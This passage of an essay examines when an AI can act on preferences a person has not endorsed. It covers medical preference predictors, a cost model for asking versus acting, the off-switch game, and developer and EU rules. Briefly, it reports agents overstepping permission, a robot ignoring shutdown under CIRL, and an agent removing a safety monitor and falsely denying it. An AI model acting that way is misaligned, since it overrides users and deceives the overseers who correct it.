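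Relias Media's *Making health decisions for others not easy on surrogate* describes a review of 40 studies in which at least a third of surrogates suffered effects such as stress, guilt or doubt from making these decisions. Knowing what the patient would have wanted was the most common source of relief.

### Predicting from similar patients

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tested whether a crude rule based on opinion polls could predict a patient's wishes as accurately as a relative acting as surrogate. The rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would refuse it otherwise. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates, despite knowing the patient, were right in 78.4% of the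 same cases. These cases were probably easier than average.

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more refined version, the patient preference predictor. Researchers would survey many people about their age, religion, education, health, attitudes and experiences, and ask what treatment they would want in various situations (Funer and Hempeler, 2026, *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*). A statistical model would then estimate how likely an incapacitated patient was to want a given treatment. For S, it might show that most young women with a similar background would not want artificial feeding.

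Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built a working preference predictor from survey data on 1,811 people in Switzerland. One model used only demographic data, another used information likely to appear in health records, and a third added more about personal preferences. All three predicted whether someone would want resuscitation more accurately than that person's partner did. The best accuracy was 70.6% on people whose data the researchers had kept out of training.

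That is good evidence that a predictor can compete with relatives on one common decision. But the predictor's 70.6% accuracy is only slightly above the 68% average for surrogates in earlier studies, and how impressive that is depends on how many participants wanted resuscitation. If 70% had given the same answer, a model that always predicted that answer would have done almost as well.

### Predicting from the patient's own words

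Earp and colleagues' personalised predictor would be a language model trained further on material from one person, such as emails, blog posts and medical records. People could add to this material while still well by answering questionnaires or playing games that require trade-offs. The model would predict which treatments the patient would want, how she would want the decision made, and how certain she would be. It might predict from S's own writing that she would want the feeding to continue, even though most similar women would not.

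The proposal has had little direct testing. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype when they replied to their critics in April, in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7% agreement between an early prototype and participants, but not how many people took part or how the test worked. The project's system learns from structured questions about medical scenarios, so the result is weak evidence of how accurate predictions from old emails would be.

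Earp and colleagues also cite an experiment in which researchers gave language models the transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 people and used the models to predict each person's answers to a general social survey. The models scored about 85%, and Earp and colleagues suggest that a medical version with the same score would be much better than most surrogates. But the score is the share of people's answers that the models matched, divided by the share that people matched themselves when they repeated the survey two weeks later. If people gave the same answer 80% of the time, a score of 85% would mean that the models matched 68% of their answers, the same as the average surrogate.

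Training a predictor can also change the person it is meant to predict. In Sim, Foong and colleagues' *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people taught an AI agent, over five scenarios, to make resuscitation decisions for them. The researchers concluded that the participants and the agent had influenced each other. High agreement after such training may therefore partly reflect preferences that the training helped to create.

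### Does a correct prediction respect the patient?

The philosophers Stephen John and Nathaniel Sharadin object that a prediction from group statistics can be right without using any of the patient's own reasons. For example, most women like S might refuse feeding because they value independence, but S might have cared more about her religion. On a strict version of this view, surrogates should consider only the reasons and evidence that the patient would have considered.

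Earp and colleagues reply that nobody holds relatives to this standard. If a man tells his daughter that he would refuse treatment in a coma, doctors will take her report seriously even if she does not know why he felt that way. Many patients cannot explain their preferences either. This is a good defence of predictions based on a patient's own words, but it supports demographic predictions less well, because the daughter is passing on something her father said.

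Marco Annoni's objection applies to both kinds of predictor. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, reports Annoni's view that respecting autonomy means following a preference the patient expressed through an act of self-determination, such as signing a directive. A remark in an email may show an inclination without being a decision. Similarly, an agent that correctly guesses which messages Emily would delete is not following a decision she made.

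Part of the answer is to ask people in advance whether they want a predictor, which data it may use and how much weight it should have. Some would probably agree. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to family involvement after learning that surrogates often do not know what patients want. Prior consent would make the prediction part of a plan the patient chose, but it can't help the people who most need a predictor, those who never thought about the matter.

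Earp and colleagues also accept that a predictor should aim at a person's deeper values rather than the choice she would have made. For example, doctors should not withhold an intravenous drug just because a morbid fear of needles would have made the patient refuse it. That is sensible for needles, but it shifts the aim towards what the patient would endorse under idealised conditions, and someone has to decide which refusals express a value and which express a fear. The accuracy tests don't measure how well a predictor identifies deeper values, because they compare predictions with the choices people state.

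### Do people's writings contain the answer?

Marchegiani argues that a personalised predictor is always either unnecessary or unhelpful. Suppose a car crash leaves a woman paralysed, brain-damaged and in need of life support. If she had recently messaged a friend that she could imagine nothing worse than such a life, her family could read that message instead. If she had never written anything relevant, the predictor would fill the gap with patterns from its general training, and her family could not tell.

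Mixed evidence may be a bigger problem for the trained model. Suppose the woman spent most of her life in a church that forbids withdrawing life support, but recently confided doubts to a friend while still telling her family what they expected to hear. The model would probably repeat the older view because it appears more often in the training data. Marchegiani would instead use AI to search her messages and show the relevant passages word for word, with their dates and sources. The family could then see both views and when she expressed them. But they might also see evidence of an affair, or secrets her friends had told her.

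I think the retrieval tool is the better choice when a patient has discussed illness or death. The dilemma is less convincing when the evidence is hundreds of weak clues, none of them worth quoting. A trained model might combine these better than a reader could, just as the full model in Spangher and colleagues' study predicted people's votes better than written criteria did. Researchers could test this for treatment preferences by comparing a trained model, a retrieval tool and a demographic model on the same people. The trained model would have to predict preferences better than the demographic one among people who never wrote about medical care.

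Poor records would affect some patients more than others. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) warns that medical records often omit the preferences of marginalised patients. Social media is flawed too, because people often post what they want others to see. Earp and colleagues would let patients exclude it, but they point out that people may also present themselves favourably when planning their care with a doctor.

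### Will families defer to the machine?

A distressed family may find it hard to reject a clear answer from a computer, especially one written in the patient's own style. Relatives who disagree might feel that they have to prove the machine wrong. A language model's output also sounds confident whether or not good evidence supports it.

Earp and colleagues would make the predictor optional, have it report its uncertainty, and leave the decision to the family and doctors. They add that relatives who disagree with the prediction could be prompted to ask whether they are following the patient's wishes or their own. These are reasonable safeguards, but a family that has read the prediction cannot forget it, and someone who wants to avoid responsibility may treat optional advice as the decision.

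Experienced surrogates seem interested in predictors but want to stay in control. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (2022), 21 of 26 surrogates supported using predictors, while the other five said they decided by the patient's best interests. Many thought surrogates should determine how decisions are made, and some feared that hospitals would use predictors to deny expensive care. We can't tell from the interviews how they would react to an actual prediction about someone they loved.

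Funer and Hempeler want more investment in tools that help people write advance directives while they can still decide. A predictor could draft one for the person to correct and approve. The person would then have actually endorsed the directive, and their family would have less reason to defer to a guess.

### What an everyday assistant lacks

Doctors reserve substituted judgement for patients who cannot decide. The American Medical Association wants doctors to involve even patients with impaired capacity as far as possible. Ruth is tired on Thursday evening, but she can answer a question about dinner. If her assistant relied on a prediction to save her the trouble, it would be using substituted judgement for someone who can answer for herself.

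Doctors also cannot avoid the decision by waiting. While S's family and doctors put it off, the feeding continues, as one side of the family wants. If Ruth's assistant does nothing, however, she can still cook or order for herself. Some of its tasks have deadlines, such as buying a train ticket before the price goes up, but usually only money or convenience is at stake.

In a hospital, identifiable people are responsible for the decision, and others can challenge it. If S's husband stood to gain from her death, her doctor could take the case to an ethics committee. When an assistant orders Ruth's dinner by itself, no one is responsible for checking its inference before the purchase, and its maker may earn a commission on the order. Unlike an unconscious patient, Ruth can complain, but only after she has paid.

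## When may an AI act on a preference the person has not endorsed?

Ruth can usually answer for herself, but an assistant that checked every detail with her would be more trouble than doing things herself. The simplest way to decide when to ask is to compare the trouble of answering a question with the expected harm from a mistake.

Let *q* be the chance that Ruth would endorse an act, *c* the cost to her if she would not, and *k* the cost of asking. An assistant that acts without asking makes a mistake with probability 1 − *q*, so its mistakes cost (1 − *q*) × *c* on average. If it asks, she loses *k* but avoids the mistake. Acting without asking is therefore better only when

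(1 − *q*) × *c* < *k*

Suppose the assistant is 90% sure what Ruth wants, and she would pay 50p to avoid being interrupted. If a mistake would cost her £1, acting without asking would lose her 10p on average, so the assistant should act. If a mistake would cost £20, the average loss would be £2, so it should ask. Acting and asking are equally good when a mistake would cost £5.

| Possible act | Chance she endorses it | Cost of a mistake | Average cost of acting | Cheaper than a 50p question? |
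|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add rice to her shopping list | 90% | £1 | 10p | Yes |
| Order a curry | 90% | £20 | £2 | No |
| Sign up for a year of meal kits | 90% | £600 | £60 | No |
| Order a curry when almost certain | 99% | £20 | 20p | Yes |

The assistant can also do nothing. If an act would save Ruth only 40p of effort and asking her about it would cost 50p, asking is never worthwhile. The assistant should then leave the matter alone unless a mistake would cost very little or be very unlikely.

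Questions also work less well when there are many, because people stop reading them. If Ruth approves a fraction *e* of mistaken requests without looking, asking is worthwhile only when (1 − *q*) × (1 − *e*) × *c* is greater than *k*. For the £20 curry, asking is still worthwhile if she approves half of the mistakes without looking (£1 against 50p), but not if she approves four fifths of them (40p against 50p). An assistant that keeps asking about rice may therefore make its question about the meal kits useless.

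### Assistance games

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues generalized this trade-off in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). In their model, now called an assistance game, a person and a robot are both rewarded according to the person's reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The robot asks a question when the answer would improve its later actions enough to outweigh the burden of asking, so nobody has to give it a rule about when to ask.

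A person who knows the robot is learning from her also has a reason to behave differently. In the paper's simulations of a simple navigation task, the robot did better after demonstrations chosen to be informative than after ones that just performed the task as well as possible. Ruth might order an unusual dish once to show the assistant what she likes about it, and ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would wrongly infer that the dish was her favourite.

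*The Off-Switch Game*, a companion paper by the same group, examines whether a robot should let a person veto its plan. Suppose a curry that Ruth endorses is worth £10 to her and one she doesn't is worth −£20. If the probability *q* that she endorses the order is 0.9, ordering without asking is worth 0.9 × £10 − 0.1 × £20, or £7. If the assistant asks first, she stops the orders she doesn't endorse, so the plan is worth £9, or £8.50 after the 50p cost of asking. Asking is therefore better by £1.50, the same as in the simple model, where asking costs 50p and acting without asking has an expected cost of £2.

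This assumes that Ruth always answers correctly. If tiredness made her turn down a quarter of the curries she would endorse, asking would be worth only 0.9 × 0.75 × £10 − £0.50, or £6.25, and the assistant would do better to order without asking her. The arithmetic is right, but it gives designers who distrust their users' judgement a reason not to ask them, and designers can also be wrong about what people value. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Ryan Carey, 2018) shows that a robot with mistaken assumptions about what people value may ignore a person who tries to switch it off.

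### What the calculation leaves out

To estimate *q* from Ruth's behaviour, the assistant has to make assumptions about how she chooses. Suppose *q* is 0.9 if it takes her orders at face value and 0.4 if it gives more weight to her wish to cook. If a mistake would cost £20, acting without asking costs £2 or £12 on average, so the assistant should ask either way. If a mistake would cost £1, acting without asking costs 10p or 60p, and the two assumptions lead to opposite answers. Uncertainty about *q* therefore affects the decision less when mistakes are expensive, because asking is usually right anyway, than when they are trivial and do little harm.

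*q* must also cover the whole act, including that nobody asked for it. Ruth may be 90% likely to want a curry but much less likely to want her assistant to order one unprompted. Pochampally's annotators supported far fewer actions when the user had not requested them, even in the same circumstances.

Asking can also help create the answer, so if Ruth has never thought about meal kits, *q* may have no settled value before she is asked. Acting without asking has the same problem, because once a box of ingredients arrives, she may come to like the arrangement because she has it. Her approval would then not show that the assistant guessed well.

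Sometimes the person can't answer. Unconscious patients are the extreme case, but Ruth might be on a flight when the fare for a train she needs is about to rise from £40 to £90. If she has asked the assistant to arrange the trip and it is 90% sure of the date, buying the ticket now has an expected saving of £45 and an expected loss of £4, from the 10% chance that the date is wrong. She would probably complain more if the assistant waited than if it bought the ticket.

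The most serious omission is that Ruth may have a claim to be asked whatever the odds. As *q* approaches 1, the average cost of mistakes approaches zero, so a sufficiently accurate assistant would never have to consult her about anything. Emily's agent deleted only emails she didn't need, and it still had no permission to delete them. We can add a cost, *w*, for acting without permission even when the guess is right:

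(1 − *q*) × *c* + *w* < *k*

If *w* is larger than *k*, no degree of accuracy makes acting better. In an emergency, *k* includes the harm done by a delay and can outweigh almost any claim. Some philosophers would object to weighing the claim against benefits at all, since an assistant could then override someone's rights by being useful enough. For rice, *w* is close to zero, but for serious matters, such as sending a message in her name or signing a contract, a flat rule against acting without permission seems better than a high value of *w*.

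### Paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices for her own good without her consent. An assistant that orders Ruth's usual curry unasked may be presumptuous, but it isn't paternalistic unless it aims to benefit her by giving her a rest from cooking. An assistant that hides the takeaway button so that she will cook is paternalistic even if it has inferred her wishes correctly.

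In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill describes a man about to cross a bridge without knowing it is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because he does not want to fall in the river. Once he knows the danger, Mill thinks the decision should be his, at least if the harm is not certain. Philosophers call this limited kind of interference soft paternalism. Ruth's assistant would have time to warn her about a 90-minute delivery, so it would not be justified in cancelling the order.

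There is a good argument for letting Ruth switch off the one-tap button and for telling her that she can. The delivery company designed the button to make ordering easy, so a defender of stronger intervention can say that her choices are already being interfered with, and that an assistant that never resists such designs leaves her under the designers' influence. But this doesn't show that the assistant should switch the button off for her. Being tired makes her choice less considered, but adults make most of their decisions while tired, distracted or hungry, and we don't normally think this entitles others to decide for them.

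The argument is stronger when someone faces a large, permanent loss and is clearly not themselves, such as a man in a manic episode who tells his agent to give away his savings. Even then, delaying the transfer and contacting someone he has named would interfere less than deciding for him how to use his money. The agent would also need good evidence of the episode, since a gift made during mania can look much like ordinary generosity from a distance.

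### Consent given in advance

Ruth can avoid much of the conflict between being asked too often and having the assistant act without permission by setting a rule beforehand. She might tell the assistant, "On weekdays, if I haven't decided by seven, order the usual, up to £20." She has then endorsed the rule, so the assistant no longer needs to guess whether she would mind. If setting up the rule takes £5 worth of her time and it replaces fifty questions that would each take 50p worth, she also saves £20 worth of time.

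Advance consent can be so vague that it covers things the person never imagined, as when Jack Luo told his agent to join "other platforms" and it made him a dating profile. It can also go out of date, as Ruth's would if she decided to save for a holiday. A clause in the terms and conditions that lets a company act on "inferred preferences" has both faults, and few customers will have read it. Good advance consent names the kind of act, limits the cost, expires or comes up for review, and is as easy to withdraw as to give.

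Permission to do something is easy to withdraw. If Ruth says "not tonight", the assistant doesn't place the order. Withdrawal is harder when she has asked the assistant to refuse her, like Alice, who wanted help resisting unhealthy food. Philosophers and psychiatrists call this a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders, so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

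Ulysses could rely on his sailors because the danger was certain, deadly and brief. But Alice might change her mind, and one burger does little harm. When she sets up the arrangement, a sensible assistant would help her choose how binding it should be. She might ask for one reminder, a ten-minute wait, or a rule she can cancel only the next morning. If she has not chosen, one reminder followed by the burger respects both of her requests reasonably well.

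### Privacy, reversibility and conflicts of interest

An accurate inference can intrude on someone even if no one acts on it. Some of Monteiro and colleagues' participants disliked inferences about them that they agreed were true. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity helps explain this. She argues that information should flow in ways that fit the setting in which people shared it. A woman who tells her doctor she is pregnant expects the midwife to find out, but not her employer.

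Actions can also reveal an inference to others. If an assistant works out that Ruth is avoiding sugar for medical reasons and adds a note to her order, the restaurant's staff learn something about her health. Asking her about it could also reveal it, for example if a kitchen speaker asks aloud and her flatmates hear. A cautious assistant would mention a sensitive inference only to the person it concerns, on a device only she can see, and would leave it out of messages, orders and shared documents unless she agrees.

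Actions that are easy to reverse have a lower *c*. An assistant can put the curry in the basket without paying, or write a reply and leave it unsent, and Ruth can easily ignore either. The benefit of reversibility depends on her noticing in time. Suppose the assistant places the order, but she can cancel within five minutes with effort worth 50p, and she spots an unwanted order 80% of the time. A mistake then costs 0.8 × £0.50 + 0.2 × £20, or £4.40 on average. At 90% confidence, acting has an expected cost of 44p, which is slightly better than asking. If she notices only 70% of the time, the expected cost is about 64p and asking is better.

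A company that earns a commission has an incentive to believe the higher figure. The same problem affects every number in the calculation (*q*, *c* and *k*), because the assistant's maker chooses how to estimate them and its costs differ from Ruth's. If it earns £3 on each order and loses nothing when she didn't want one, it gains by never asking. Making it refund unwanted orders helps, but perhaps not enough. At 90% accuracy, averaged over all orders, it would earn £2.70 from the wanted ones and lose £2 on the unwanted ones, so it would still profit from acting without asking.

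Disclosing the commission would not correct the estimates. A fixed rule that the assistant must ask before spending money would sometimes be inefficient, but Ruth and a regulator could both check whether the company had followed it. A breach would be much harder for the company to hide than an optimistic value of *q*.

### Five kinds of preference, four uses

An assistant may nearly always leave an inference unused, though doing so is sometimes unkind. If Ruth has been describing symptoms of iron deficiency for months, an assistant that noticed and kept quiet would serve her poorly. The table suggests reasonable defaults for the other uses when the person has given no instructions.

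| Kind of preference | Tell the person | Let it shape an answer | Act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could state it but has not (no coriander) | Ask when it matters | Yes | If cheap and easy to undo, within a task she has set |
| Tacit (the same Thai restaurant) | Show her options to compare | Yes, but keep other options visible | Only with her permission |
| Not yet formed (meal kits) | Present it as a suggestion | Describe the options evenly | No |
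| Ambivalent (cooking or takeaway) | Mention both sides | Include both sides | Only under a rule she has set |
| Unaware of it or rejects it (wanting agreement, or a cigarette) | Gently, if it would help and she is open to it | Not without her knowledge | No |

The coriander row is the easiest case. If Ruth asks for a curry and the assistant knows from her complaints that she hates coriander, leaving it out is part of doing the job well. She has authorised the order, and the inference only fills in a detail. The assistant could not use the same inference to justify placing an order she had not requested.

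Putting a person's usual Thai restaurant first is helpful, but if the assistant removed all the others, neither she nor the assistant could discover that her taste had changed.

If Ruth has no preference yet, acting first can produce the approval that later seems to justify it. If she is ambivalent, an assistant that acts is making the decision for her. If she has decided, and has written a rule for her weaker moments, the assistant should follow that rule on the terms she set.

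It would be wrong to offer the ex-smoker at the party a cigarette, because her considered refusal outweighs any behavioural evidence that she wants one. The manager who promotes people who agree with him has not noticed this pattern, so an assistant helping him with promotions could point it out. If it silently favoured agreeable candidates because he seems to like them, it would act on a preference he disowns and harm other people. Silently favouring candidates who disagree with him would mean correcting his bias without telling him.

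### What developers have adopted

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how their models should behave, and both want the models to look beyond a user's literal words. *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic also uses in training, asks Claude to pay attention to what users want from the present exchange, the goals behind it, and their "background desiderata". These are implicit standards that a user might not mention even if asked to spell out her goals, such as keeping a program in its current coding language.

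This covers most preferences that people could state but have not, and many tacit ones, but it does not mean Claude may always act on them. If a user asks Claude to fix one bug and Claude notices others, Askell and colleagues assume she probably wants her code to work, so they want Claude to point out the other bugs but not necessarily fix them. Pointing them out voices an inference about what she wants without acting on it. Askell and colleagues also warn Claude against making "too many of its own assumptions about what the user 'really' wants", and tell it to ask when a request is truly ambiguous.

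Claude should also respect a user's right to decide about "things within their own life and purview". If she wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is unwise, Claude can say so but should then do it her way. But it should also consider her long-term wellbeing and encourage her to rely on it only in ways she would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but it is different if she has said she wants to improve. By that standard, Ruth's remark about cooking gives an assistant some reason to doubt that she would endorse relying on it to arrange a takeaway every night.

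These principles can conflict, and Askell and colleagues mostly leave Claude to weigh them. They prefer good judgement to strict rules because rules fail in situations nobody foresaw. But they accept that rules make more sense when mistakes are severe enough for predictability to matter, which is a reason to have a rule for payments. They also say that caution has drawbacks and that being unhelpful is never automatically safe.

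OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the new version treats faithfulness to human intent as the foundation and adds sections on context and on supporting people's own choices. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations their instructions do not cover.

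The Spec firmly limits what a model may do with that understanding. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI says that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines her agency and risks paternalism. If a user is about to send an angry email she might regret, the model can raise this and help her think, but it should not treat its prediction of what she might conclude "as a decision the user has already made". This is almost exactly the distinction between predicted and actual endorsement, and OpenAI chooses actual endorsement as the standard.

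*OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises more practical rules from the Model Spec's section on context. The model should keep what a user said separate from what it inferred, and should not turn a single request into a lasting preference. Inferred preferences must never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank. When something is unclear, sensitive or expensive, the model should state its assumption or ask. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user if a supplier's bank details have changed. If a user has mentioned her pregnancy in an earlier chat, the model must not reveal it in a draft message to her colleagues.

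OpenAI had already added rules for agents in September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an agent may act only with "explicit or implicit agreement" on the permitted actions and their costs, like a consultant under contract, and should prefer reversible actions. The word "implicit" is open to dispute. Ruth gave her assistant her card details, and a delivery company could argue that this implied agreement to occasional curry orders.

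Mowshowitz notes that the new Spec also moved the rule about side effects from the root level, which nobody can override, to the user level. He reports an AI model's opinion that this makes no practical difference, but it may matter when a third party builds the product. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) allowed developers as well as users to override user-level rules explicitly, and Mowshowitz describes the hierarchy as fundamentally unchanged. So a delivery company that built an assistant on GPT could probably relax the rule for its customers. The assistant could not relax it based on an inference from a customer's history, because hints can override only rules at the lowest level.

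OpenAI promises not to allow its models to be used for manipulation or "for undermining human autonomy", and the October 2026 rewrite kept that commitment. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that the models should aim to benefit the user, not to increase revenue or time spent on the site. Anthropic likewise does not want Claude to encourage excessive engagement. However, Askell and colleagues tell Claude to follow a business customer's unusual instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate reason for them and little potential for harm. An instruction to suggest takeaways first when a user asks for dinner ideas would probably pass. Businesses can't remove some protections for users, but a slight commercial tilt in a list of dinner ideas is hard for anyone to see.

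Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. That seems fair, since everyone agrees that an agent should query changed bank details. Neither document says how sure an assistant must be before it acts, or how it should respond to Ruth's request for a curry four days after she resolved to cook.

Both companies admit that their models do not always follow these documents. Constantin mentions a case that OpenAI disclosed a week before the new Spec appeared, in which an agent got rid of a safety monitor and afterwards gave a false denial. Users can test some of the rules themselves. For example, Cornelißen suggests asking a model why it personalised an answer, since the Spec requires an honest explanation.

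### What European law covers

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. For the ban to apply, the technique must aim to materially distort a person's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

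The ban could well cover an assistant that talked a lonely man into emptying his savings account, but it would not cover one that nudged Ruth into choosing a curry, because that would not cause significant harm. The Act's preamble mentions harms that build up over time, so many small pushes might count together, but someone would have to show that the system caused the harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or their social or economic situation, but it does not list evening tiredness.

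Data protection law applies earlier, when a company makes or stores an inference. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), personal data includes any information relating to an identifiable person, so "prefers takeaway on work nights" counts even though Ruth never said it. The company needs a legal basis for using it, such as her consent or a contract with her. She can ask to see it, have it corrected if it is wrong, and in some cases object to its use.

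Stricter rules protect information about health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and a few other subjects. Companies generally may not process it without explicit consent or another specific exemption. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted these rules broadly. In a 2022 Lithuanian case, it held that they cover data that reveals such facts only indirectly, such as the published name of an official's partner, which could disclose the official's sexual orientation. In 2024 it held that the details customers enter when ordering medicines from a pharmacy's online shop are health data, even if the medicines need no prescription.

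An assistant that inferred an iron deficiency from Ruth's complaints would therefore be handling health data. It is less clear where sensitive data ends, because so much behaviour hints at facts of this kind. A man who always orders halal food probably reveals his religion to the restaurant, but the restaurant needs to know his order to serve him.

The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as refusing a loan. Ordering dinner probably does not qualify, and the rule has exceptions for explicit consent and for decisions necessary for a contract.

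The two laws cover severe manipulation and the handling of information. Neither requires an assistant to check that a person endorses an ordinary purchase before making it. If Ruth's assistant correctly infers that she wants a curry, uses only data it may lawfully use, doesn't mislead her and charges her card, it may not have broken either law. Whether she has to pay would depend on contract law and the authority she gave the assistant when she installed it. European consumers can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days, but that right doesn't extend to food that spoils quickly, so Ruth probably couldn't cancel the order.
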